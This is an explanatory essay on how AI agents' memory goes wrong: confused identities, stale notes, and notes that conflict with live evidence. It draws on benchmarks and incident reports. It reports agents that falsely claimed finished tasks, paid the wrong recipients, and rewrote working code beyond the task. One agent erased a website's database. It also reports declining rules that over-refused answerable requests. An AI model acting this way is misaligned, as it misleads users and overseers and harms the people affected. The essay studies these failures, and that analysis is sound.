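Sometimes the right response is to supply nothing. For 60 requests with no stored answer, every method without a rule for declining supplied another person's value. One rule declined all 60 and only 0.2% of the answerable requests on the main benchmark, because it had a list of the six kinds of fact in the benchmark. A general rule without the list declined none of the 60 but wrongly declined 15.8% of the answerable requests.

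Declining did even more harm on LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations, where the general rule, at a stricter setting, caught 95% of the unanswerable requests but also rejected 73.9% of the answerable ones. Ahuja and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a memory system called Mem0, which declined 99 of their 100 unanswerable questions and 86.7% of the answerable ones. An operator would probably switch off an agent that refused to act on most of its correct notes.

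The scoring rule also failed on LoCoMo. When a question was about a speaker who shared a first name with others, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from the conversation of another speaker with that name. The memory had stored different people under the same name, "john", so the rule had no separate candidates to score.

The errors arise in the same way with servers and jobs, but the percentages do not carry over, because the researchers decided how many names would collide and gave the memory correct information about who was in each conversation. For an agent working on a server, the machine it is logged in to plays the role of the person in the conversation. A memory could rank notes about that machine first, but a filter that returned only those notes would fail when somebody asked about the warehouse job while the agent was logged in to the web server. Two jobs stored only as `report`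 present the same problem as the Johns. Jobs are easier to tell apart than people, though, because a host name and a full path usually identify exactly one job, and a registry of unique identifiers can use them.

Agents that write free-form notes also invent names as they go, which makes them more likely to record one thing under several names. Deng and Sinchaisri had a model assign keys, without a fixed vocabulary, to 1,198 messages from LongMemEval, another public collection. The model used 1,025 different keys. For 32 facts that changed over time, it never gave the old and new versions the same key. When the researchers showed it the existing keys, it gave both versions the same key in 6.2% of the pairs, but the share of keys it reused across unrelated questions rose from 4.2% to 29.4%.

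### The reply that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped believing in

A mistaken identity can also make an agent disbelieve a true record. This happened in the AI Village, an ongoing experiment in which language models use virtual desktop computers, pursue goals together and talk in a shared chat. In November 2025, their goal was to start blogs, one for each agent. The Claude models were bad at telling each other apart.

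On 26 November, a reader commented on one of Claude Opus 4.5's posts, asking whether its training made it too gullible for long tasks. Opus 4.5 replied the next morning and mentioned the comment in the chat at 10:29. At 10:41 another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, announced that the reader had left the question on Sonnet 4.5's own blog, "as I mentioned earlier". The earlier message had come from Opus 4.5.

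Sonnet 4.5 searched all four of its posts for the comment and found nothing. At 10:54 it reported a "false completion", a task that an agent believes it has finished but hasn't. It concluded that the comment did not seem to exist.

Opus 4.5 then began to doubt that it had replied. At 10:58 it found the right explanation, that the comment would have been on its own blog and not on Sonnet 4.5's, but it still checked whether its reply existed. The blog's website showed a "1" beside an icon, and clicking the icon opened an empty reply form. Opus 4.5 took this as proof that it had never replied, told the other agents so, and replied again.

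When it tried to view the new reply, it found both replies. It still published a post about gullibility that repeated the claim that it had imagined the first reply, and then added that an earlier reply had turned up after all. It corrected the mistake in the chat shortly after noon, once another reader had pointed it out. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had mistaken itself for Opus 4.5 and written its own post in answer to the comment.

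Sonnet 4.5 mistook two blogs for one, since an agent called Claude could describe either as "my Substack". It searched thoroughly but in the wrong place, and the empty result was then taken as evidence against a true statement. The shared name started the doubt, and a confusing website seemed to confirm it. Opus 4.5 did not remember writing the reply that could have settled the matter.

The same sequence could occur with the shop's servers. Suppose the price job is running on the web server. An agent looks for it on the warehouse server, finds only the stock count, and writes "earlier note was wrong, price job never installed". In the next session, the agent believes the correction and installs a second copy. A duplicate price report is harmless, as was the duplicate comment, but a duplicate of a job that charges customers could charge them twice.

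This was one episode with models that are now a year old, and the misleading record was another agent's chat message, not a note Opus 4.5 had written to itself. But it shows that a correction needs as much checking as the claim it replaces.

### How close does the evidence come to deployed services?

There is little direct evidence that agents confuse two live services because their notes use the same name for both. The closest cases are individual reports, most of them about projects and folders.

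In *The One File That Stopped My AI Agent From Asking 'Which Project?'*, Lamb, the founder of a technology company, describes an assistant that worked across more than 30 projects. It confused an important client with an internal research project that had the same acronym. The relevant information was scattered over memory files and old notes, and some of it was only in Lamb's head. Lamb does not describe any damage from the mix-up.

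*The two trees*, a blog post in the voice of an autonomous agent, describes an agent with two directories called `explorations`. The agent wrote its current notes in one, and the other held fourteen files left over from an earlier layout. Its memory index pointed to the old directory. Some of the links were also broken, which nobody noticed because a broken link in a text file looks the same as a working one. If the agent had followed a working link, it would have opened a real note in a directory with the right name, and would have had no obvious reason to suspect that a newer directory existed. The post does not describe a session in which this happened.

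Coding tools can make the same errors before an agent writes any notes, because they use a folder's location to decide which project a memory belongs to. According to Lhotka (2026), Claude Code treats the same repository as two projects if it is at `C:\src\foo` on one computer and `D:\dev\foo` on another. *How Claude Code Remembers Your Project* describes a similar split after somebody moves a folder: Claude Code starts afresh without showing an error, and the old memory stays under the old path. In *Chat history fragmented under WSL*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms that one folder can get several identities depending on how the user opens it. A user of Google's Antigravity reports a similar problem in *AG2 project identity mapping corruption*.

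An agent's tools can also treat two systems as one. According to Docs.rs' *Module path_codec*, documentation for a third-party program that reads Claude Code's files, Claude Code turns a path into a folder name by replacing every character except unaccented letters, digits and hyphens with a hyphen. Under that rule, `/srv/shop/a/report` and `/srv/shop-a/report` both become `-srv-shop-a-report`. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in Vectorize's *Claude Code Cross-Project Memory*, says that all the subdirectories of one repository share a memory. If the shop kept the code for both its jobs in one repository, notes about both would be stored together, and an agent could tell them apart only by their wording. In *Context referencing some folders with the same name is bugged*, a user selected the `front` folder from each of two projects, and the Cursor editor displayed the same path for both.

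In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, a developer showed an agent the errors from a failed build on Netlify, a web hosting service. The agent replied that the files named in the errors did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings. The developer ran the build again and got errors in the same files. The agent may have been looking at a different copy of the project from the one Netlify was building, but the study classifies the cause as impossible to determine.

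Agents have also acted on the wrong live system when neither a shared name nor a note misled them. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 erased all 22 tables of a website's database in July 2026. The model had given the database's address to a tool that was meant for disposable copies and emptied any database it was given.

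## Why do notes fall behind the system, and how much harm does that do?

A note can describe the right system correctly and become false later if it isn't updated when the system changes. Suppose the shop finally installs its nightly job, and the agent writes "Nightly job runs at 02:00", which is now true. In May the job moves to 04:00. From then on the note is stale, but nothing in its wording shows this.

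This could happen in several ways. The agent may have rescheduled the job without updating the note. It may have updated the note in one file and left an older copy in another. Or a colleague may have rescheduled the job without telling the agent, so the new time never appeared in any of the agent's sessions.

### When nobody updates the notes

*AI Memory Confusion* (linou518, 2026) describes an agent that ran into this problem while looking after a company's servers. On 14 February 2026, it was given the small task of adding the key for a web search service to OpenClaw, an AI assistant program, on one of the servers. According to its notes, OpenClaw ran there in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and settings. When the agent tried to enter the container, it found that the container did not exist and Docker itself was not running.

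The agent tried several more times and suspected that the container had stopped unexpectedly. Then it read the recent operation logs and found that OpenClaw had moved out of Docker on 13 February and now ran directly on the server. Two files the agent relied on, `TOOLS.md` and `MEMORY.md`, still described the containers.

It is unclear from the post, which is written in the agent's voice, whether the agent or a person did the migration. If the agent did it, it changed the system and forgot to update the note. If a person did it, the agent could still have learned of the change from the logs, as it eventually did.

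The notes were wrong within a day, but the only harm was a few failed commands, because the stale note led the agent to try something that could not work. If the old container had still been running beside the new installation, the agent could have entered it, added the key to a copy of OpenClaw that nobody used, and reported success.

Few things prompt an agent to update a note after a change. The task is finished once the server works, and the agent won't need the note until a later session because the new facts are still in its context.

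### When the agent updates one copy of several

In *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, melodykoh describes an agent, acting as a kind of chief of staff, that paused a set of background jobs and recorded the pause in one file. Three other files still listed the jobs as running. Later the agent read these notes and reported the jobs as broken, without realising that it had paused them itself.

The report makes sense if the agent relied on what most of its notes said, since a job that should be running and isn't looks broken. In this case a person knew the jobs had been paused on purpose, but an agent working alone might have restarted them, thinking they had failed.

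The same agent's `MEMORY.md` file contained a rule marked as settled. When melodykoh later replaced the rule, the old version stayed in the file, and the agent followed it for weeks. These accounts are one operator's recollections, with no logs to support them.

Having the correct information does not always stop a model from using an outdated value. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about long conversations. It got 36 wrong, and two language models that judged the answers attributed 16 of those errors to outdated values. That is only about 5% of all the questions, and human judges tended to blame outdated values less often. Outdated values accounted for a larger share of the failures on questions that drew on several sessions (10 of 14) than on questions that only required the latest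 version of a fact (2 of 8).

Each extra copy of a fact, including the second entry that a false split creates, is another one the agent can forget to update. Often the new information does not mention the old fact. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark, tests this situation with 400 scenarios.

### When the change is silent

A change is silent if the agent receives no message, log entry or error about it. Better note-taking cannot help with such changes, because the agent has nothing to write down.

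Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what agents do after a system changes. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for a meeting's participants was `attendees` in one version of the calendar and `guests` in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. If the version had changed and the agent used the old field name, the service accepted the request, confirmed it as usual and stored a meeting without participants.

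In one set of tests, the documentation was incomplete. It might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and those with outdated experience in 26% to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user the task was done.

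The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. When the meaning of a number had changed, 70% of the inexperienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt, but at most 6% of the experienced ones did. The experienced agents were just as confident when their experience was out of date as when it was current.

In those tests the experience was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also had agents write a memory file after the first task and loaded it into a new session. Between 60% and 73% of the files recorded the old field or value. An outdated file lowered success by 27 percentage points compared with a valid one, about half the loss with conversation history (53 points). Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, which may partly explain the smaller loss. None of the six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and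 the services were artificial, but real services can also give no warning. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production services ignored a field they did not recognise and returned no error.

Deployed systems change silently in much the same way. If a colleague moves the shop's price database to a new server and leaves the old one running, the agent's query still works but returns the prices from the day of the move.

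### Why doesn't the agent find out?

The agent in the Docker case corrected its notes within the session, but some stale notes last much longer. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, explain one reason with the example of an online service, "API X", that times out several times. The service may have failed permanently, or it may be limiting requests for a few minutes. The agent saves "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes a call that could show the note is wrong. Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error.

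They trace it to what the memory throws away. Suppose that after the timeouts, the evidence makes a permanent failure 60% likely and a temporary limit 40% likely. In general, if *b*(*h*) is the probability of each explanation *h*, a typical memory stores only the most probable one:

ĥ = argmax b(h)

The note omits the 40%, which was the reason to try again. Correcting the note to "API X works" does not solve the problem either, since the agent may reverse the correction after the next brief timeout.

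Liao and colleagues propose a memory, BeliefMem, that keeps each explanation with its own probability. New evidence of strength Δ for an explanation raises its probability *p* as follows, up to a maximum of 0.99:

p_new = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

To illustrate how BeliefMem updates probabilities, suppose "API X has failed" starts at 0.5 and each timeout has a strength of 0.3. Three more timeouts raise the probability to 0.65, 0.76 and 0.83. An agent that sees 0.83 next to a rival explanation has some reason to retry. But the rule counts the timeouts as independent evidence, even if all three happened in the same bad minute. The probability also does not fall as time passes, although old entries become less likely to be retrieved. A successful call would cut the probability to 0.25, but the agent has to make that call first. BeliefMem had the best average results on two public benchmarks, one of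 long conversations and one of simulated household tasks, but the API example was not one of the experiments.

Whether an agent notices that a note is stale depends on what happens when it acts on the note. Acting on "OpenClaw runs in a container" produced an error message, which exposed the mistake. An agent that reads "API X failed" doesn't call the API, so it gets no evidence that the note is out of date. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the agents did act, but the service's confirmation looked like success. Agents that used the old form and then looked at the stored result corrected themselves in 94 of 97 runs, which suggests that the error persisted more because agents hadn't seen the result than because they were stubborn.

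In the shop, the stale note that lasts longest might be "supplier's price feed is down, use last week's file". Because the report would still appear every morning and look normal, the agent would have no reason to try the feed again, and the file would become more and more out of date.

### How much harm did stale notes do in StaleWorld?

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) measured the harm with StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in a simulated set of apps, including a music player, email and the payment service Venmo. In each task, the agent must either answer a question, such as which song has the most plays, or take an action, such as paying back a friend whose phone number the user supplies. The agent does each task in six separate episodes. It keeps its notes between episodes, but the apps' databases return to their starting state.

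Every task has a stable world and a changed world. In the stable world, the databases start out the same in all six episodes. In the changed world, after the third episode, Ren and Zhang alter the records that determine the right answer or target. For example, the friend's phone number might now belong to somebody else. The agent gets no notice of the change. Ren and Zhang also work out the new correct result for each task, so an agent that finds it gets credit.

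The main results cover 700 of the tasks. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. One agent retrieved its notes from earlier episodes, and another had no memory. The table gives the share of episodes in which each succeeded.

| Agent | Stable world, episodes 1–3 | Stable world, episodes 4–6 | Changed world, episodes 1–3 | Changed world, episodes 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
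| With memory | 0.786 | 0.834 | 0.784 | **0.184** |
| Without memory | 0.730 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.689 |

In the last three episodes, then, the agent with memory scored 0.834 if nothing had changed and 0.184 if something had. To separate the effect of the change from that of practice, Ren and Zhang used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the agent's gain or loss in the changed world and subtracts its gain or loss in the stable world over the same episodes:

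DiD = (changed, after − changed, before) − (stable, after − stable, before)

For the agent with memory:

DiD = (0.184 − 0.784) − (0.834 − 0.786) = −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648

The second bracket is included because the agent also lost the improvement of about 5 percentage points that it would have made if nothing had changed. For the agent without memory, the result is −0.028, so the altered tasks were at most slightly harder in themselves. Nearly all of the loss came from having the old notes.

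The two agents also failed in different ways. This table covers the 2,100 episodes after the change:

| Outcome | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 387 | 1,447 |
| Outdated answer | 1,215 | 0 |
| Action on the wrong target | 143 | 1 |
| Ran out of steps | 339 | 569 |
| Some other wrong answer | 16 | 83 |

Without memory, the agent usually failed by running out of steps, so the user at least knew the task was unfinished. With memory, it usually gave an answer that had once been correct. Across all 787 tasks, there were 1,260 episodes in which the agent had to answer a question again after the change, having solved it before, and it gave the old answer every time. Success was 14.7% in the first episode after the change and only 20.3% in the next two, because the agent got no feedback that it had been wrong.

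The 143 wrong targets are the more serious result. The agent sent payments to people who should not have received them and texted phone numbers that had changed hands. This happened in about one in six of the 849 episodes of tasks that required an action, and it never happened before the change.

On those same action tasks, the agent with memory still succeeded in more episodes (43.3% versus 37.1%). Its notes helped it finish tasks within the step limit. They may not explain the whole lead, because across all 700 tasks this agent was already slightly ahead in the first episode, before it had any notes. Ren and Zhang attribute an early advantage on action tasks to the wording of its prompt. But the agent was also paying strangers, and anyone comparing only success rates would have judged it the better one.

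The drop also occurs when requests are reworded. When Ren and Zhang put notes on 56 tasks into one shared memory and reworded the requests, success in the last three episodes was 91.7% in the stable world and 25.6% in the changed one. A second model from the same family fell from 49.7% to 9.0% in a smaller test. The gap was narrower on a more varied set of 87 tasks, where the agent with memory scored 63.6% in the stable world and 36.8% in the changed one. The 36.8% was still worse than the 55.2% it would have scored without memory.

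StaleWorld resembles the problem of deployed systems in one way, because the agent acts on records that somebody else has changed. But the apps are simulated, both models are fairly small, and the agent's notes are about answers and payees, not servers. Ren and Zhang designed the benchmark partly to test their own remedy, which is to attach checks to the notes that a program can rerun before the agent uses the notes.

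### Two other comparisons with no memory

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also found that old notes can be worse than none. It simulated streams of 160 tasks in which the tool that works for a given type of task can change without notice. For 40 tasks in each stream, the old choice was wrong. On those tasks, a memory that kept every entry active had a success rate of 21.0%, compared with 30.9% for no memory. In a version that worked with real files, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%. The paper's own system, which withdraws an entry after enough newer results contradict it, reached 95.0% in both versions.

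A memory that replaced old entries with new ones also scored only 21.0%. It saved a new entry only after a success, so an old entry that kept causing failures was never replaced. The note "API X failed" survives for much the same reason.

These experiments used a fixed program in place of a language model. They show how each rule for managing memory performs if the agent trusts what it retrieves, but they don't measure how often a real model would trust it. The harm also depends heavily on what the memory is compared with. In a simulation of changing user preferences, the memory that kept everything scored 13.8% during the reversal. Having no memory scored 83.7%, because the current session already contained feedback about the new preference.

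The third comparison is WK-Drift, a benchmark of question answering, coding and clinical tasks from before and after a change. According to Ren and Zhang, its results show that outdated procedures in memory can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. But WK-Drift gives the agent a description of each change, so it does not test changes the agent isn't told about. It also has no matching set of tasks without a change, which makes it harder to tell how much of a drop in performance is due to memory and how much to harder tasks.

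### When is no memory better than old memory?

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which keeping everything is worse than having no memory. Let ξ be the probability that the memory brings up an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the benefit of the notes that are still correct. Old memory loses to no memory if

ξ × η > b

Suppose the memory returns an outdated value for 40% of requests and the agent follows it half the time. Those errors lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the correct notes raise accuracy by only 11 points, the agent would do better without any notes.

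StaleWorld sets ξ close to its maximum. After the third episode, every task in the changed world had a different answer or target, and no real workplace changes that completely overnight. When Ren and Zhang altered only unrelated records, the agent with memory succeeded in about 83% of episodes, the same as in the stable world. Memory also made successful tasks cheaper there, at 1.4 cents each compared with 3.3 cents without it. In the changed world, each successful task cost 6.3 cents with memory and 3.5 cents without.

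Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much change it takes to make memory a bad bet. In the last three episodes, memory added 11 percentage points when the relevant record was unchanged (0.834 − 0.724) and cost 50.5 points when it had changed (0.689 − 0.184). If a share *q* of tasks involves a changed record, the two effects cancel when

0.110 × (1 − q) = 0.505 × q

This gives *q* ≈ 0.18, so the agent with memory would succeed more often overall if fewer than about 18% of tasks were affected. The tests by Xu and colleagues with incomplete documentation give a much higher threshold, about 48%, because valid experience raised success by 37 points there and outdated experience lowered it by 40. Memory helps more when the agent cannot easily find the answer again. An agent that can check the scheduler with one command gains little from a note about the nightly job, but a note may be the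 only record of why somebody postponed a job.

Both thresholds count every failure as equally bad, which is wrong for actions. On the StaleWorld action tasks, memory raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of acting on the wrong target by 16.7 points. If acting on the wrong target, such as sending money to a stranger, does more than about 0.37 times as much harm as a completed task does good, the agent does better without memory. Most people would surely put the harm higher than that. The 0.37 figure again assumes that every relevant record has changed. If only one in twenty had changed, wrong targets would be rare, and whether the notes were worth keeping would depend on how much harm a single mistake could do.

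The results therefore suggest that agents should not trust old notes about things that change, but they do not show that agents should stop taking notes. The threshold applies separately to each kind of note. A shop's prices may change daily and its server's address once in several years, so an agent could do well to keep a note of the address and look up the prices.

### Which notes go out of date fastest?

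There is little data on how often agents' notes go out of date, but Filae's *Staleness* (2026) gives a rough indication. Filae is an agent that scanned the 291 memories it had collected over 342 sessions since January 2026. The scan checked for old dates, counts that might have changed, missing files, dead links and claims about running services, and it flagged 79 memories (27%).

| Kind of memory | Flagged | Total | Share |
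|---|---|---|---|
| Context (the state of something at a particular time) | 48 | 121 | 40% |
| Preference | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Fact | 10 | 45 | 22% |
| Pattern (how something tends to behave) | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| Core | 2 | 13 | 15% |

The scanner flagged descriptions of a current state, such as the number of tests in a program, more than twice as often as descriptions of recurring behaviour. A difference is expected, but the scanner exaggerates it because it can flag a sentence only if it contains a date, number, path, link or status. For example, one of Filae's patterns is that replying to a reply creates a detached thread. If somebody fixed that bug, the memory would be false and the scanner would still pass it. A flag is also only a sign of possible staleness, and a memory with an old date in it may still be true.

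The flagged memories had gone out of date in different ways. Counts fell behind gradually. Four memories gave the number of Filae's essays as 55, 58, 63 and 76, and by the time of the audit there were 82. Claims that a service was live could be true one day and false the next. Nineteen memories contained file paths from a Docker container that Filae had once run in, and all of those paths stopped working at once when Filae moved to macOS. The memory that Filae retrieved most often, 134 times in all, contained one of them.

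Filae deleted only five memories after the audit. Many of the others were still partly right, correctly describing how a system worked but giving a path that no longer existed.

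## When a note and the evidence disagree, which does the agent follow?

Suppose that on Thursday the agent loads its note, "Nightly job runs at 02:00", then lists the jobs in the server's scheduler and finds that the price report is not there. The agent now has both the note and the evidence against it in its context window, whereas in StaleWorld it got no notice that anything had changed.

The agent now needs to notice that the note and the list disagree. It should tell the manager, who may know why the job is missing. It also needs to act on the better source by installing the job and leaving the database query alone. An agent can notice and report the disagreement but still act on the note, for example by rewriting the query and then mentioning the empty scheduler in its final message.

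### Forty projects with an outdated instruction file

The clearest evidence comes from instruction files. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. The file might require `print` statements while every existing module used logging. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for one style could not determine the result.

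Xu and Wu then had two agents add a feature to each project. One was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the other was the command-line version of Codex, running GPT-6 Sol. The prompt described the feature but did not mention conventions. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified each choice in the new code as matching the instruction file, the existing code or neither.

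| | Claude Code, no extra sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, no extra sentence | Codex, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. But Claude Code followed it less than half the time on money and on configuration.

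In 79 runs, Claude Code evidently noticed the conflict and reported it, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched CLAUDE.md. One of its replies listed existing modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 60 runs it followed the file and left the old code alone. In the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Codex could hardly have rewritten the code without seeing that it differed from the file, so not mentioning the conflict doesn't show that Codex failed to notice it.

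The extra sentence tells the agent that when "a repository's documentation and its existing code disagree", it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list in its final reply every inconsistency it found. With this sentence added, 91.4% of choices matched the code and no agent rewrote existing modules, so the agents were already able to follow the code and needed only the instruction.

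An earlier study by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, also found that agents follow written standards over code. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted. The study also measured how often agents wrote code in the better of two ways. They did so in 100% of decisions when a correct standard agreed with the code, in 33% when they had only the code as an example, and in 0% when a standard required the worse way. The bad standard was therefore more harmful than having none, because without it the agents would sometimes have copied the good code.

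### Between noticing and acting

The same gap appears when models read conflicting documents. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, gave models documents over several turns of a conversation, some of them misleading, then asked for a recommendation on a matter such as health or technical safety. Of the four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often (51% of the time) and also gave dangerous recommendations most often (67%). Mistral-7B did both least often (12% and 18%). Prompts that encouraged caution made all the models acknowledge more contradictions, but made some of them less safe.

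The percentages are unreliable because the models were small and old, and the automated judges that scored the answers agreed poorly with people. But a smaller set of human judgements supported the main finding that acknowledging a contradiction did not predict a safe answer.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) suggests that models usually act on the decisions they reach. When two models had to label their decision explicitly, their action differed from it in only 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. An earlier analysis reported much higher rates because its program misread the models' reasoning. If this holds for coding agents, their error in handling a conflict between notes and evidence comes before the decision, when they settle which source should count. Claude Code's replies fit this, since it described the conflict accurately and then sided with the file.

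### Three lines that had really gone out of date

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage. The researchers took three outdated lines from the instruction files of active public projects instead of writing the conflicts themselves. Each line had been correct until somebody moved the code it referred to, and had then stayed in its file through between 2 and 13 further edits. The researchers prepared 22 bug-fixing tasks and gave agents the outdated line, a corrected version or no line. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the tasks in Claude Code, in a total of 732 runs.

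| Outdated line | Runs with this line that used the old path | Runs with this line that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| A command for running the tests | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

Agents used the old path when the task led them to it. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the outdated command. No task in the second project required the file whose location was wrong in the notes, and no agent looked for it. In the third, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs even though the bug report named the correct module.

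In 130 of the 133 runs where the agent used an old path, it found the current one, typically within two more tool calls. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected extra work only for Sonnet on the test command, where it needed 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the line was correct. That result is tentative because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

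The outdated command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. This failure was easy to miss because the agents had added an instruction to show only part of the output, which also made the shell report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet still fixed the bug in all 40 runs.

Far fewer agents told the user about the outdated line. Only 21 of the 133 final messages mentioned it. None proposed correcting it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, so the agents may have considered the file outside its scope. Haiku sometimes gave this reason for leaving other outdated lines alone. But with the line still in the file, the next session would load it and have to recover again.

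Deleting the line was worse than correcting it. Without a test command, Sonnet needed 7.8 calls, as many as with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In the third project, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it. The two results are compatible because an agent can copy a convention from the surrounding code, but the code may not show which command runs the tests.

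### Why do the two studies give such different impressions?

The main reason is that an agent soon finds out when a path in its notes is outdated, because the folder it tries to open is missing. If it follows an outdated convention, such as writing `print` in a project that uses logging, the program still runs, so nothing forces it to reconsider. Xu and Wu measured which source the agent preferred when both were usable, while Mehtiyev and colleagues mostly measured how well it coped when one of them was not.

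The studies also measured different things. Xu and Wu looked at the style of the new code, which directly shows whether the agent followed the file. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, the final code was often the same whichever line the agent had read. On four of the tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same change, so nobody could have told from the result which line the agent had read.

The difference in reporting is harder to explain, because both studies used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs in the first study, but in only 17 of the 71 runs where it used an old path in the second. A likely reason is that a conflict over style affects the code the agent hands over, while a missing folder is a problem the agent has already worked around. Sonnet usually mentioned the missing test folder when it ran into the problem while checking its repair,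 but never when it did so earlier, while reproducing the bug. The two situations involved different bugs, though, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

A stale note about a deployed system may or may not cause an error. The one about the Docker container soon did. But a query to the shop's old price database would still work if nobody had switched off its server, and the agent might keep using that database even after seeing the new address in a configuration file.

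### What if the question assumes the old fact?

The way a person words a request can also decide which source the agent uses. *STALE* tests this with conversations between a user and an assistant, so it concerns personal-assistant memory. In each of its 400 scenarios, a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it outright. A user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, for instance. The benchmark then asks three kinds of question:

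- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- A loaded question assumes that it does: since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bicycle need?
- A practical question mentions neither fact: how should the user get to work this week?

The table gives the share of correct answers when both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives.

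| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| LightMem (a memory system, using GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always tell that the old fact was out of date when asked directly, but it usually went along with the old fact when a question took it for granted. Scores were lower when the new remark affected the old one only indirectly, as the broken leg affects the commute, with Gemini getting 69% of the direct questions right and 14% of the loaded ones. Its overall score of 55.2% was the best of any existing system. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

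The models read the conversation itself, including both remarks, so missing evidence does not explain their low scores on loaded questions. LightMem had to retrieve the evidence first. It found the newer remark in 77.5% of cases for direct and loaded questions, but even when it found that remark for a loaded question, its answer was wrong 99% of the time. The old remark usually came first in the search results. LightMem could also have dealt with the conflict earlier, when it stored the new remark. The old remark was among the three most similar entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

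Thursday's complaint to the shop's agent is a loaded question of this kind. A manager who writes "the nightly report still shows Monday's prices" assumes in good faith that there is a nightly job. The agent's note contains the same assumption, so the agent could mistake the complaint for a second source that confirms the note.

### Correct answers from systems that missed the conflict

An agent can also give the right answer without noticing the conflict. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on the simulated histories of 12 users, each with about 52 sessions. Some facts changed, such as a user's job. Some preferences depended on circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. In other cases, a later session contained a false statement about something that could not have changed, such as the user's birthplace.

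The best system, MemOS, answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly across the three kinds of conflict. The researchers also asked the systems whether the history contained contradictory statements about the facts that could not change. No system recognised more than 25% of these contradictions. Memobase recognised only 7% but gave the correct fact 42% of the time, perhaps because it retrieved the true statement and not the false one.

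Low recognition therefore does not prove that a model saw both statements and missed the conflict. In most of the systems, most wrong answers occurred because the system had not retrieved the right memory. LangMem, by contrast, retrieved the current fact for 78% of questions about facts that had changed, but answered only 50% of all such questions correctly. All six systems used a small model, which may explain some of the wrong answers.

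The false statements about birthplaces also show why "believe the newest entry" is a poor general rule. An agent that follows it will accept a later mistake as readily as a real change, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the AI Village.

### Why would an agent follow the note?

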